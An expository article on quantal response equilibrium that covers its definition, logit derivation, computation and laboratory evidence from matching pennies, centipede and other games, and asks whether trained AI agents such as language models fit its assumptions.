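# Quantal response equilibrium as a model of AI agents that make mistakes

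## Games, best responses and players who make mistakes

Quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each player's result depends on what the others do. It describes players who choose better actions more often than worse ones but don't always choose the best, and who expect the other players to do the same. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced the concept in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (1995) and fitted it to data from various laboratory experiments with people. AI systems now face similar choices when they bid, bargain or work alongside other AI systems, and they also make mistakes. Whether the model fits them depends on what sort of mistakes they make and what they expect of each other.

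QRE is a loosened version of an older idea, Nash equilibrium, and the older idea has to come first.

### Matching pennies

Two players, Row and Column, each lay down a coin at the same moment. Row wins if the coins match and Column wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. A payoff matrix holds the whole game, with Row's payoff first in each cell:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
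|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A game in this form consists of a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions (van Damme, 2002, *Strategic Equilibrium*). The players choose simultaneously and independently. A player may also use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, such as 0.7 to heads and 0.3 to tails.

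The expected payoff of an action is the average of its possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. If Column plays heads with probability q, Row's expected payoff is q from heads and 1 − q from tails. At q = 0.7, these expected payoffs are 0.7 and 0.3. Row's best response, the choice with the highest expected payoff, is then to play heads every time rather than 70% of the time. The two actions tie only at q = 0.5, where any mixture of them is a best response.

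A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. In matching pennies, no pair of definite actions is an equilibrium, because the losing player would gain by switching. Uneven mixtures aren't equilibria either. If Row chooses heads more than half the time, Column's best response is to always choose tails, but Row would then do better by always choosing tails too. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads with probability 0.5. John Nash proved around 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, provided players can choose their actions at random.

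### What Nash equilibrium assumes

The definition contains an assumption about choice and another about belief.

Nash equilibrium assumes that players make no mistakes in choosing their actions. An action slightly worse than the best one gets probability zero, just as a ruinous action does. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) stress in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium* that choices in Nash equilibrium depend only on the sign of a payoff difference, not its size.

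The assumption about belief is that players' expectations of one another are correct. Row's 50–50 mixture is a best response to what Column actually does, so if Row chooses based on a belief about Column, that belief must be right. The mixed strategy can itself be read as a belief. Van Damme explains that "heads with probability 0.5" can be Column's estimate of what Row will do, so Row need not toss the coin.

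Nash gave one argument for how players could reach correct expectations by reasoning. If a game has a single rational prediction and every player knows it, then the prediction must be an equilibrium, because it would not be rational if knowing it gave some player a reason to act differently. Arguments of this type work only if players have beliefs about each other's beliefs, and often only if they have common belief. A group has common belief in something when everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. For example, two players have common belief in the rules of a game if a referee reads them aloud to both at one table, but not if each reads the same rules in a private note, because neither can then be sure what the other has read.

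Game theorists more often speak of common knowledge, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* presents common belief as a weaker form of it. Even common knowledge that everyone is rational doesn't guarantee correct expectations. In matching pennies, Row can play heads expecting Column to play heads, while Column plays tails expecting Row to play heads. Row's expectation is wrong, but neither player is irrational. Nash had a second justification for equilibrium that requires much less reasoning from the players. If they play the same game repeatedly and learn from experience without looking ahead, they may still reach an equilibrium.

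### How people depart from it

In the matching pennies game above, people in laboratories do choose each side about half the time, but their play departs from equilibrium when the payoffs are lopsided. In an experiment published in 1995, Jack Ochs changed only Row's prize for a match on heads, raising it from 1 to 4 in one version and to 9 in another. Call the prize X and the probability that Column plays heads q. Row is indifferent between heads and tails when Xq = 1 − q, so in equilibrium q is 1/(X + 1), which is 0.2 for a prize of 4 and 0.1 for a prize of 9. Because Column's payoffs have not changed, Column is still indifferent only if Row plays heads half the time. Oddly, then, a bigger prize for Row should change Column's behaviour but not Row's.

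Row's choices did change. Sixteen people took part in each version, in fixed roles and with random partners, for 56 to 64 rounds. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) reexamines these data and reports that Row players chose heads more often when the prize on heads was larger. Most people would guess this before learning any game theory. The departure from Nash equilibrium is also regular, and its direction can be predicted from the payoffs, so a theory should be able to use it.

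Nash equilibrium fails more starkly in the centipede game, devised by the economist Robert Rosenthal. Two players take turns, and at each turn the mover can take the money on the table, which ends the game, or pass. In the version that Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, the first mover, A, can take $4 and leave B with $1. If A passes, B can take $8 and leave A with $2, and the sums keep growing with each pass until a known last turn. A mover who reasons backwards from that last turn should take at once, because the other player would take next. Every Nash equilibrium of the game has A taking on the first move, but in experiments fewer than 10% of first movers did so. When other experimenters raised the potential payoffs to thousands of dollars, people took earlier more often, but still far from always.

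Passing on the first move can be A's best response if B is likely enough to pass too. Suppose the pot keeps doubling, so that A could take $16 on the third move. If B passes on the second move with probability p, then passing first and taking on the third move earns A an average of 2(1 − p) + 16p dollars, which exceeds the sure $4 when p is above 1/7. B might pass by mistake, or because B thinks A might make a mistake later. So it isn't enough to compute the Nash equilibrium and then add noise, because players respond to each other's errors, and those responses can move play far from what error-free players would do.

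Other games show the same pattern as these two. Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, studied a series of games that people played only once. For each game, they found a set of payoffs at which behaviour agreed well with Nash equilibrium, but when they changed the payoffs, it no longer did.

Players can also depart from Nash equilibrium because they dislike risk, not because they make errors. In a further matching pennies experiment, Goeree and colleagues gave each player a safe action that paid 200 or 160 and a risky one that paid 370 or 10. If players care only about their average winnings, Column chooses the risky action 53% of the time in Nash equilibrium, and no amount of QRE error can bring that below 50%. In the experiment, Column chose it 35% of the time. Adding risk aversion to the model accounted for the gap. An analyst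 who assumed that players wanted only to maximize their average winnings would have counted sensible caution as a mistake. Analysts can misjudge any agent in this way if its real objective differs from the payoffs in their matrix.

### Models of error before 1995

Psychologists had a theory of mistakes long before game theorists did. People judging which of two lights is brighter almost never err when the difference is large, but come close to guessing when it is tiny. Duncan Luce's 1959 rule makes the probability of choosing an option its strength divided by the sum of all the strengths, so options worth 2 and 1 get probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3. The rule has a flaw when applied to games, because adding 10 to both payoffs changes nothing strategically but makes the probabilities nearly equal. The economist Daniel McFadden built on this work to forecast how individual travellers choose between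 car, bus and train. In Access Magazine in 2002, McFadden recalled predicting that San Francisco's new BART railway would carry 6.3% of work trips, when the official forecast was about 15%. The outcome was 6.2%, although McFadden conceded that some errors in the model had cancelled out. In game theory, Reinhard Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) introduced a stricter notion of equilibrium, based on the idea that a reasonable equilibrium should survive "trembles", or small mistakes, by one's opponents. Selten let the trembles shrink to nothing, using them to rule out implausible equilibria rather than to describe behaviour. Rosenthal (1989), in *A bounded-rationality approach to the study of noncooperative games*, came much nearer to QRE by giving up best responses and requiring only that an action's probability never fall as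 its expected payoff rises.

McKelvey and Palfrey added a general framework that joined the two lines of work. The strengths in Luce's rule are fixed properties of lights and sounds. In a game, the corresponding quantities are expected payoffs, which depend on how often the other players err, and their errors depend in turn on yours. QRE is a set of choice probabilities in which each player's probabilities follow from the expected payoffs that the other players' probabilities produce.

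### Agents that come out of training

The players in all of this work were people. A learned agent is a system that acquired its rule for choosing actions through training, rather than having it written by a programmer. Researchers call this rule a policy. It gives each available action a probability in each situation the agent may meet, so in a game like matching pennies it is a mixed strategy.

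In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the agent acts and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The training procedure then adjusts the agent's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more probable. The reward is often a computable proxy for what the developers want. Developers usually start from an existing model, called the reference policy, and often subtract a penalty from the reward if the agent strays too far from it. The finished policy is therefore a compromise between scoring well and resembling the reference policy.

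Language models are currently the learned agents of most interest. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. If the model has to answer "heads" or "tails" in one word, its probabilities for those two words are its mixed strategy. If it writes out some reasoning first, as current models usually do, the probability of heads is the combined probability of all the texts that end in "heads". Researchers can't read this off directly, so they have to estimate it by running the model many times and counting how often it answers "heads".

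The user or developer can often set a sampling temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities the model samples from. If a one-word answer is heads with probability 0.8 and tails with probability 0.2 at temperature 1, the probability of heads rises to about 0.94 at temperature 0.5 and drops to about 0.67 at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives its most probable answer every time. Temperature is only partly comparable to a measure of how error-prone a player is, because lowering it makes the most probable answer more likely, and that answer may be wrong.

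A learned agent literally chooses at random, as QRE assumes players do, but QRE also assumes that players make an error less often the more they would lose by it. A language model that favours "heads" because of a pattern in its training text might favour it just as strongly for a prize of 9 as for a prize of 1. QRE further assumes that each player correctly anticipates how often the others will make mistakes. Training on a reward does not obviously require an agent to anticipate anything, and an agent that learned against one set of opponents may later face quite different ones. Do the errors and beliefs of trained systems fit these assumptions? If the agents lack such beliefs, can training still bring them to the same equilibrium?

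## How quantal response equilibrium is defined and computed

The matching pennies game with a prize of 9 is small enough to work through completely. Its payoffs are:

| | Column plays heads | Column plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays heads** | 9, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row plays tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Row plays heads with probability r and Column plays heads with probability c. In Nash equilibrium, r = 0.5 and c = 0.1.

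### Adding a shock to each payoff

McKelvey and Palfrey started by assuming that players always choose what is best for them, but that the payoff matrix leaves out part of their payoffs. The missing part is a payoff shock, a random amount added to each action's payoff that only the player choosing can see. It might reflect a passing mood or a liking for heads. Economists now call this version structural QRE.

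Row begins by working out expected payoffs, which are 9c for heads and 1 − c for tails. Row then adds the shock for each action, ε(H) or ε(T), and chooses the action with the larger total. So Row plays heads if

9c + ε(H) > 1 − c + ε(T).

Column knows the distribution of Row's shocks but not their values, so Row's choice looks random to Column. Rearranging the inequality shows that Row plays heads whenever ε(T) − ε(H) is less than 10c − 1. If F(x) is the probability that the difference between two shocks is less than x, then r = F(10c − 1). On average, Column earns 1 − r from heads and r from tails, so if Column's shocks have the same distribution as Row's, c = F(1 − 2r).

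Each equation depends on the solution to the other. A QRE is a pair of probabilities, r and c, that satisfies both at once. This pair is a fixed point, because calculating the expected payoffs from r and c, adding the shocks, and finding how often each action has the highest total gives the same r and c. Larger games work the same way with more equations.

The shocks need only average zero, have a probability density and be independent between players, though one player's shocks to different actions may be correlated. Under these conditions a QRE always exists. Expected payoffs, and therefore responses, change continuously with the players' mixed strategies, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from the set of mixed strategies into itself has at least one fixed point.

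### The logit formula

To compute predictions from the model, an analyst has to choose a distribution for the shocks. Nearly everyone draws them independently from the extreme-value distribution, in which the probability that a shock is below t is exp(−exp(−λt)). The parameter λ is called the precision. The standard deviation of a shock is about 1.28/λ, so the shocks shrink as λ grows. The distribution's mean isn't zero, but subtracting the same constant from every shock changes no choice.

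This odd-looking distribution is popular because it leads to a simple formula. Suppose action j has expected payoff u(j) and its shock happens to be t. Then j beats a rival action k if k's shock is below t + u(j) − u(k), which has probability exp(−exp(−λ(t + u(j) − u(k)))). The shocks are independent, so the probability that j beats all its rivals is the product of these terms. What remains is to average that product over every value t could take. Let S be the sum of exp(−λ(u(j) − u(k))) over all actions k, including j itself. The average comes to

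∫ λ exp(−λt) exp(−S exp(−λt)) dt = 1/S,

and multiplying the top and bottom of 1/S by exp(λu(j)) gives

probability of j = exp(λu(j)) / [sum of exp(λu(k)) over all actions k].

This is the logit response. With two actions it depends only on the difference between their expected payoffs, so in the matching pennies game

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(10c − 1))) and c = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2r))).

Language models use the same formula to turn their internal scores into token probabilities, with 1/temperature in place of λ. But those scores are not expected payoffs, so we can't infer a model's λ in a game from its sampling temperature.

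The formula can also be derived without any shocks. Suppose Row chooses the probabilities directly and maximises

expected payoff + (1/λ) × entropy.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It equals minus the sum of p ln p, which is 0 when one outcome is certain and about 0.69 for a fair coin. When expected payoff plus 1/λ times entropy is at its maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another cannot raise the total, so u(j) − (1/λ)(ln p(j) + 1) must be the same for every action. Solving for p(j) makes it proportional to exp(λu(j)), which is the logit response again. The maximum is unique because entropy is strictly concave.

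Suppose λ = 1 and Column plays heads with probability 0.313. Heads is worth 2.81 to Row and tails 0.69. Always playing heads has no entropy and scores 2.81. Tossing a fair coin scores 2.44, the sum of an expected payoff of 1.75 and an entropy of 0.69. The logit response plays heads with probability 0.894 and scores 2.93, with an expected payoff of 2.59 and an entropy of 0.34. If picking the best action every time takes effort, the entropy term can be read as accounting for that effort, with 1/λ as its weight.

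### Solving the example

At λ = 1 the equilibrium is r ≈ 0.894 and c ≈ 0.313, which is easy to check. When Column plays heads with probability 0.313, heads is worth 2.13 more than tails to Row. Since exp(2.13) is about 8.4, Row plays heads 8.4 times as often as tails, or 89% of the time. When Row does this, tails is worth 0.79 more than heads to Column, so Column plays heads 0.455 times as often as tails, or 31% of the time.

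| λ | Row plays heads | Column plays heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.50 | 0.10 |

As λ rises, Column moves steadily towards its Nash probability, but Row first moves away from its own. Row's probability of heads climbs to nearly 0.90 around λ = 1.15 before falling. When λ is small, Row barely responds to payoffs. At moderate values, Row responds to the prize of 9, and Column doesn't avoid heads reliably enough to deter Row. At large values, Column reacts so sharply to even a slight lean towards heads that c stays close to 0.1, and Row gains little by favouring heads. Leaving out the shocks, both players earn more in the QRE at λ = 1 than in Nash equilibrium. Row averages 2.59 instead of 0.9, and Column 0.65 instead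 of 0.5.

In QRE, Row's own prize affects Row's behaviour, as it does in the laboratory but not in Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium can't be r = 0.5, because Column would then play heads half the time, making heads worth 4.5 to Row and tails 0.5. Goeree and colleagues proved in 2005 that a larger prize always makes Row play heads more often in this game. Suppose the prize rose and Row played heads no more often than before. Column would then play heads at least as often as before. Together with the larger prize, this would make heads worth more to Row, so Row would play it more often, which contradicts the assumption.

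The obvious way to find the solution is to guess r, compute c from it, compute a new r from c and repeat. This works at λ = 1 but fails at λ = 5, even from a starting guess of 0.70 when the answer is 0.702. Within a few rounds r is jumping between almost 1 and about 0.01, and it never settles. In a two-by-two game like this one, substituting one equation into the other leaves one equation in one unknown, which a spreadsheet can solve. For larger games, Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, recommends following a path from λ = 0, where the solution is known because every action has equal probability. The software raises λ in small steps and corrects the solution after each. Turocy puts the practical limit at about 100 actions in total across the players.

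### What happens as the errors vanish

As λ goes to zero, the probability of each of a player's n actions goes to 1/n. As λ goes to infinity, the logit response approaches a best response, and McKelvey and Palfrey proved that any limit of logit equilibria is then a Nash equilibrium. Many games have several Nash equilibria, but in almost every game the path of logit equilibria that starts from uniform play at λ = 0 leads to just one of them, so QRE can also be used to select a Nash equilibrium.

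A game of shared effort, with payoffs from Goeree and colleagues, shows how the selection works. Each of two players chooses high or low effort. Low effort pays 0.6. High effort pays 1.2 if the other player also chooses it and 0.2 if not. "Both high" and "both low" are Nash equilibria. At λ = 0 each player chooses high effort half the time, so high effort pays 0.7 on average, slightly more than low effort. As λ rises from zero, each player becomes more likely to choose high effort, which raises its expected payoff for the other, and the path ends at "both high". If there are three players and high effort pays 1.2 only when all three choose it, its average payoff at λ = 0 is only 0.45. The path then leads to everyone choosing low effort, although they would all be better off at the other equilibrium. Other QREs still exist at large λ, including ones near the equilibrium that the path doesn't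 reach. The selected equilibrium is the one connected to random play, but real players may not end up there.

### Is the player wrong, or the observer ignorant?

In structural QRE, players make no mistakes. When Row plays tails at λ = 1, which happens in about 11% of rounds, the shocks have made tails worth more to Row in that round. The choice looks like an error only to an observer who can't see the shocks. In the alternative, regular QRE, there are no shocks, so Row's payoffs are exactly those in the matrix and Row gives up 2.13 on average by playing tails. *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations* (Liu and Maccheroni, 2023) traces this split to an older one in decision theory, between models in which preferences vary and choice is always optimal, and models in which preferences stay fixed and choice itself is imperfect. Liu and Maccheroni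 think researchers have paid too little attention to it.

Mistakes and private reasons can both produce the same logit probabilities, so we can't distinguish them by counting how often Row plays heads. The distinction matters to someone who wants to intervene, because advice to play heads every time would help if Row plays tails by mistake but do harm if Row has private reasons for doing so.

Regular QRE starts directly from a response function, a rule that turns expected payoffs into probabilities. Goeree and colleagues require it to satisfy four axioms:

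- Interiority: every action has a probability above zero.
- Continuity: the probabilities change smoothly as expected payoffs change.
- Responsiveness: if an action's expected payoff rises and the others stay the same, its probability rises.
- Monotonicity: an action with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

A regular QRE is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy all four axioms, and Brouwer's theorem again guarantees that one exists. The logit response satisfies the axioms, as do many other rules.

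Structural QRE doesn't automatically satisfy monotonicity. Suppose three actions pay 1, 2 and 3, and only the worst has a widely varying shock. That shock will sometimes make the worst action look best, while the middle action almost never will, so the player chooses the worst action more often than the middle one. Drawing the shocks independently from one common distribution rules this out. *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2007) shows that without some such restriction, structural QRE can fit any behaviour in any game.

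In other respects, the structural version is stricter. Because its shocks are added to payoffs, only payoff differences can matter, so adding 10 to every payoff leaves behaviour unchanged. It also implies that raising one action's payoff never makes any other action more likely. The four axioms require neither property. For example, when payoffs are positive, they allow a version of Luce's rule in which each action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ, and so depends on the ratios of payoffs.

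### Precision and the size of payoffs

The formula takes the exponential of λ times a payoff. That product must be a pure number, so the precision λ is measured in units of 1/payoff. A λ of 2 with payoffs in dollars is the same as a λ of 0.02 with payoffs in cents, so a value of λ means very little without its units.

Restating payoffs in cents instead of dollars changes λ but not behaviour, whereas actually paying people more can change what they do. Selten and Chmura (2008) point out in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2×2-Games* that multiplying all the payoffs by a number has the same effect as multiplying λ by it. If the matching pennies prizes were five times as large and λ stayed at 1, the players would behave as they do at λ = 5 in the original game. Row would play heads 70% of the time instead of 89%, while the Nash equilibrium would stay the same. Larger prizes change behaviour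 because the shocks don't grow with them, so a liking for heads worth one dollar matters when the prize is a dollar but hardly matters when it is a thousand.

Goeree and colleagues give reasons to doubt that λ stays fixed when the stakes change. A 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. They also cite an experiment by Susan Laury and Charles Holt in which raising payoffs from several dollars to several hundred did not make people's choices any less variable. A logit response with fixed λ predicts that choices become less variable as the stakes rise. Luce's power rule fitted those data better, because multiplying all payoffs by the same number leaves its probabilities unchanged.

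### Games with successive moves

In the centipede game a player may have to choose several times. Treating a player's whole plan, such as "pass now, take later", as a single action with a single error makes the prediction depend on how the analyst lists the plans. A first mover with two turns could take at once, pass then take, or pass both times. If all three plans are equally likely, the chance of taking at once is 1/3, but listing "take at once" twice, with a different intention for the second turn each time, raises it to 1/2. To avoid this, McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, gave each decision its own separate error, as if a different agent of the player made it. The result is called agent QRE. In a game where players see all earlier moves, the analyst computes agent QRE by working backwards from the last decision.

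In one laboratory version, the player at the fourth and last decision can take 320 cents or pass and get 160. Goeree and colleagues fitted Luce's power rule to the data with λ = 1.16, which gives a 69% chance of taking here. The player at the third decision can take 160 cents. A player who passes instead gets 80 cents if the other player then takes, which has probability 0.69, and 640 otherwise. Passing is therefore worth about 253 cents on average, and the chance of taking is only 37%. The same calculation gives 27% for the second decision and 16% for the first. The observed rates, from first decision to last, were 7%, 38%, 64% and 75%. The model correctly predicts that the rate rises but underestimates how steeply, and its prediction for the third decision is 27 points too low. McKelvey and Palfrey had earlier explained the passing by assuming that some players were altruists. Their 1998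 model could account for it with errors alone.

### Fitting the model to people

In 1995, McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed choices most probable. They converted all payoffs to 1982 US cents so that values of λ from different experiments would share a unit. Turocy repeated their calculations for Ochs's game with the prize of 4 and got the same values of λ but a different figure for how well the model fitted.

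| Rounds | Row heads, observed | Row heads, fitted | Column heads, observed | Column heads, fitted | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 1.85 |
| 17–32 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.20 | effectively infinite |

In rounds 33 to 48 the fit is almost perfect, while Nash equilibrium, with 0.5 and 0.2, misses both players by about ten percentage points. In the four rounds covered by the last line, each side more often chose the action that paid worse against what the other side was doing. The fit for those rounds is still the Nash equilibrium, because no logit QRE of this game has Row playing heads less than half the time, and the Nash equilibrium is the nearest one to the data. The last line therefore doesn't show that the players had learned to stop making mistakes. Turocy also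 tried a simpler method, which computes expected payoffs from the observed frequencies and fits λ to those. For the same four rounds it gave λ = 0, which means completely random choice.

Estimates of λ from small samples are imprecise even when the model is exactly right. Turocy simulated 100 sets of 50 plays with a true λ of 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 but ranged from 0 to 5.2, and a quarter were below 1.05. Estimates also differ between games. The 1995 estimates, in the same units, were about 1.3 for a game with four actions per player and 0.25 for one with five. Goeree and colleagues warn that there is no reason in advance to expect a λ that fits one experiment to fit another with different people and payments.

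A λ estimated from one game can still predict behavior well in another. In a pricing experiment that Goeree and colleagues describe, two sellers each chose a price between 60 and 160. Both received the lower of the two prices, but the seller who had asked for more sold less. Undercutting the other seller is always profitable, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to ask 60. The average price was 68 when the higher-priced seller sold a fifth as much as the other, and 121 when that seller sold four fifths as much. Logit QRE, with a λ estimated from an earlier experiment on a different game, predicted 128 for the second case. Errors can push prices well above 60 because a seller whose rival may ask a high price by mistake loses less by asking a fairly high price too, which gives the rival a reason to go higher.

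QRE can also correctly predict the direction of a change when Nash equilibrium does not. Suppose everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one member volunteers, and volunteering costs 0.2. In the Nash equilibrium where all members volunteer with the same probability, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 12.5% in a group of three to 22% in a group of twelve. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, that chance fell steadily as groups grew from three to twelve. QRE predicts that it goes to zero in very large groups, because each member volunteers by error at some minimum rate regardless of group size, and only one volunteer is needed.

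Selten and Chmura gave QRE a harder test than beating Nash equilibrium by also comparing it with three other theories. At the University of Bonn, 864 students played twelve two-by-two games. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, against random opponents from a small group. Logit QRE was fitted with a single λ for all twelve games. In action-sampling equilibrium, a player remembers seven of the opponents' past choices and plays the best response to that sample. In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player compares six past payoffs from each action. In impulse balance equilibrium, players tend to move towards whichever action would have earned more last time, with losses counting double. In these three theories, the randomness comes from experience, and players don't need to know how often their opponents err. Selten and Chmura ranked impulse balance first, then payoff sampling, action sampling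 and QRE, with Nash equilibrium last.

That ranking rested partly on calculation errors. Their best λ for QRE was 8.84, which makes its predictions nearly the same as Nash equilibrium's. In their first game, one player chose "up" 8% of the time and the other chose "left" 69% of the time. QRE predicts 7% and 88% with λ = 8.84, but 4% and 63% with λ = 1, which is much closer overall. Brunner, Camerer and Goeree (2011), in *A Correction and Re-Examination of "Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2 x 2 Games"*, corrected the errors and found that Nash equilibrium was clearly the worst and the other four theories were about equally good. They also argued that impulse balance had an unfair advantage because it alone counted losses double. When the other three non-Nash theories also counted losses double, they fit data from earlier experiments better than impulse balance did.

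In a 2011 reply with Sebastian Goerg, *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2 Games*, Selten and Chmura acknowledged the mistakes but still concluded that both sampling theories did better than QRE and that impulse balance did at least as well. People in these games may therefore be best-responding to a few remembered rounds, without the correct beliefs about one another's errors that QRE assumes.

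## What the model predicts when errors may depend on payoffs

In QRE, the chance of a mistake depends on how much payoff the player loses by making it. At λ = 1, a player with two actions chooses the worse one 48% of the time if it is worse by 0.1, 27% if it is worse by 1, and less than 1% if it is worse by 5. The usual statement that QRE assumes errors independent of payoffs is easy to misread, because it refers to the distribution of the payoff shocks, which stays the same whatever the payoffs are. The shocks favour the worse action by more than 1 in 27% of rounds, which is enough to cause a mistake when that action is worse by 1 but seldom enough when it is worse by 5.

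Haile and colleagues point out that players might not make larger mistakes less often if the shocks grew in proportion to the payoff difference, because a player would then choose the worse action equally often however large the difference was.

### Four assumptions about the shocks

Applications of QRE usually rest on four separate assumptions:

- Invariance: a player's shocks keep the same distribution when payoffs change.
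- Independent and identical shocks across actions: Row's shock to heads reveals nothing about Row's shock to tails, and both come from the same distribution.
- Independence between players: Row's shocks reveal nothing about Column's.
- Independence between repetitions: players draw new shocks each round, unrelated to those of earlier rounds.

Of the four assumptions, the definition of structural QRE includes only independence between players. An analyst who fits a single logit λ to many rounds of several games also assumes the other three.

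Independence between repetitions matters for data analysis. If Row drew one pair of shocks and kept it for a whole session, Row would play the same action every round as long as Column's behaviour stayed the same. Fifty rounds would then contain only one observation of Row's shocks. Column would also soon notice the repetition. Separate runs of a language model on the same prompt are independent draws, but in a single long conversation the record of earlier rounds can influence later choices.

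Independence between players is testable, because independent shocks lead to statistically independent actions. Agents that run on the same model may fail that test.

### How structural QRE can fit any behaviour

Haile and colleagues proved that without further restrictions on the shocks, data from a single game can't refute structural QRE. Their theorem applies to every matrix game with finitely many players and actions. Take any mixed strategies, one per player, that give every action a probability above zero. Some set of mean-zero shocks makes those strategies a QRE. The analyst can even keep half of the usual assumption about actions, since suitable shocks exist in both of these classes:

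- shocks that are independent across a player's actions but have different distributions;
- shocks that have the same distribution for every action but depend on one another.

The shocks are independent between players in both cases, so the theorem covers any frequencies with which players choose their actions, but not correlation between players' choices.

For example, suppose that in the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, Row plays heads 10% of the time and Column plays heads 20%. Heads is then worth 1.8 to Row and tails 0.8, while heads is worth 0.9 to Column and tails 0.1. Both players mostly play tails even though they would do better with heads.

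An action that is worse by d will be chosen 90% of the time if its shock is slightly above d with probability 0.9 and minus nine times that amount with probability 0.1. This shock has a mean of zero, as the definition requires. For Row, tails is worse by 1, so its shock can be 1.1 with probability 0.9 and −9.9 with probability 0.1. For Column, tails is worse by 0.8 and has to be chosen 80% of the time, so its shock can be 0.9 with probability 0.8 and −3.6 with probability 0.2. Heads needs no shock for either player. Each player now maximises payoff plus shock and correctly anticipates the other's probabilities, so this strange behaviour is a structural QRE. The definition also requires shocks to have a probability density, which shocks with only two values lack, but Haile and colleagues show that a mixture of narrow bell curves can replace them and still match the probabilities exactly.

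With more than two actions, the analyst sets the shocks one action at a time. Suppose the target probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first action gets a shock that is positive with probability 0.5 and negative otherwise. The shock is large enough that the action beats all the others when it is positive and loses to all of them when it is negative. The second action gets a smaller shock that is positive with probability 0.6, so it wins in 0.6 of the remaining half, or 30% of all cases. The third action wins in the other 20%.

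Shocks with identical distributions can also make Row choose the lower-paying action more often, if the shocks depend on each other. Suppose Row's shock to heads is uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. The shock to tails is that number plus 2, minus 20 if the result exceeds 10, so it has the same distribution. The shock to tails is then larger by 2 in 90% of cases and smaller by 18 in the other 10%. Since heads pays only 1 more than tails, Row chooses tails 90% of the time.

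### Why independent, identical shocks prevent this

If the two shocks are drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The shock to tails is therefore as likely to be above the shock to heads by a given amount as below it by that amount. An action that is worse by d is chosen only if its shock exceeds the other action's by more than d, which happens at most half the time. In the rigged examples the shocks also average zero, but they favour tails nine times out of ten, and a rare, huge penalty to tails offsets this in the average.

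Goeree and colleagues proved that monotonicity always holds when the shocks are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution stays the same however we reassign them among the actions. Exchangeable shocks need not be independent, but every pair must have the same correlation. With two actions, even independent normal shocks with different variances satisfy monotonicity, because their difference is still symmetric around zero. With three actions, as in the earlier example with payoffs of 1, 2 and 3, unequal variances can break monotonicity and even reverse the whole ranking. Goeree and colleagues knew of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

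Nearly all applications assume independent, identical shocks, so the theorem doesn't make their results empty. But a good fit is informative only to the extent that the added assumptions restrict what the model can predict, and this varies from game to game. In a symmetric game with two actions, where both players behave alike, there is only one probability to explain, and λ can be adjusted to fit it. Haile and colleagues give another example, a three-action game from the 1995 paper. For λ above a certain level, logit QRE gives one action almost no probability and can divide the rest between the other two in nearly any proportion that favours the Nash action. They advise analysts to compute the whole range of outcomes that their version of QRE allows in a game before treating a good fit as support for the model.

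### What regular QRE rules out

Regular QRE was a direct reply to this criticism. It has no shocks that could be chosen to produce a desired result, and its monotonicity axiom rules out the behaviour in the example above. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 9, heads is better for Row whenever Column plays heads more than 10% of the time, and tails is better for Column whenever Row plays heads more than 50% of the time. Suppose Row played heads less than 50% of the time. Column would then have to play heads at least 50% of the time, which would make heads better for Row, so Row would have to play heads more than 50% of the time, a contradiction. Row must therefore play heads at least 50% of the time, which means Column can play heads at most 50% of the time. Column must also play heads at least 10% of the time, because otherwise tails would be better for Row, and Row would play heads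 less than 50% of the time.

These limits form a rectangle that is 0.5 by 0.4, which covers a fifth of all possible pairs of probabilities. The rigged example, at 0.1 and 0.2, lies outside it. If both players have the same λ, the logit equilibria lie on a single curve within the rectangle. If Row and Column may have different values of λ, the logit equilibria fill the whole interior, so in this game independent, identical shocks can produce essentially everything that regular QRE allows.

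With the prize of 4 that Ochs used, the rectangle covers 15% of the possibilities. The observed frequencies in all three blocks of sixteen rounds lie inside it. The frequencies in the last four rounds fall just outside, but a shortfall of four percentage points in so few rounds could easily be chance.

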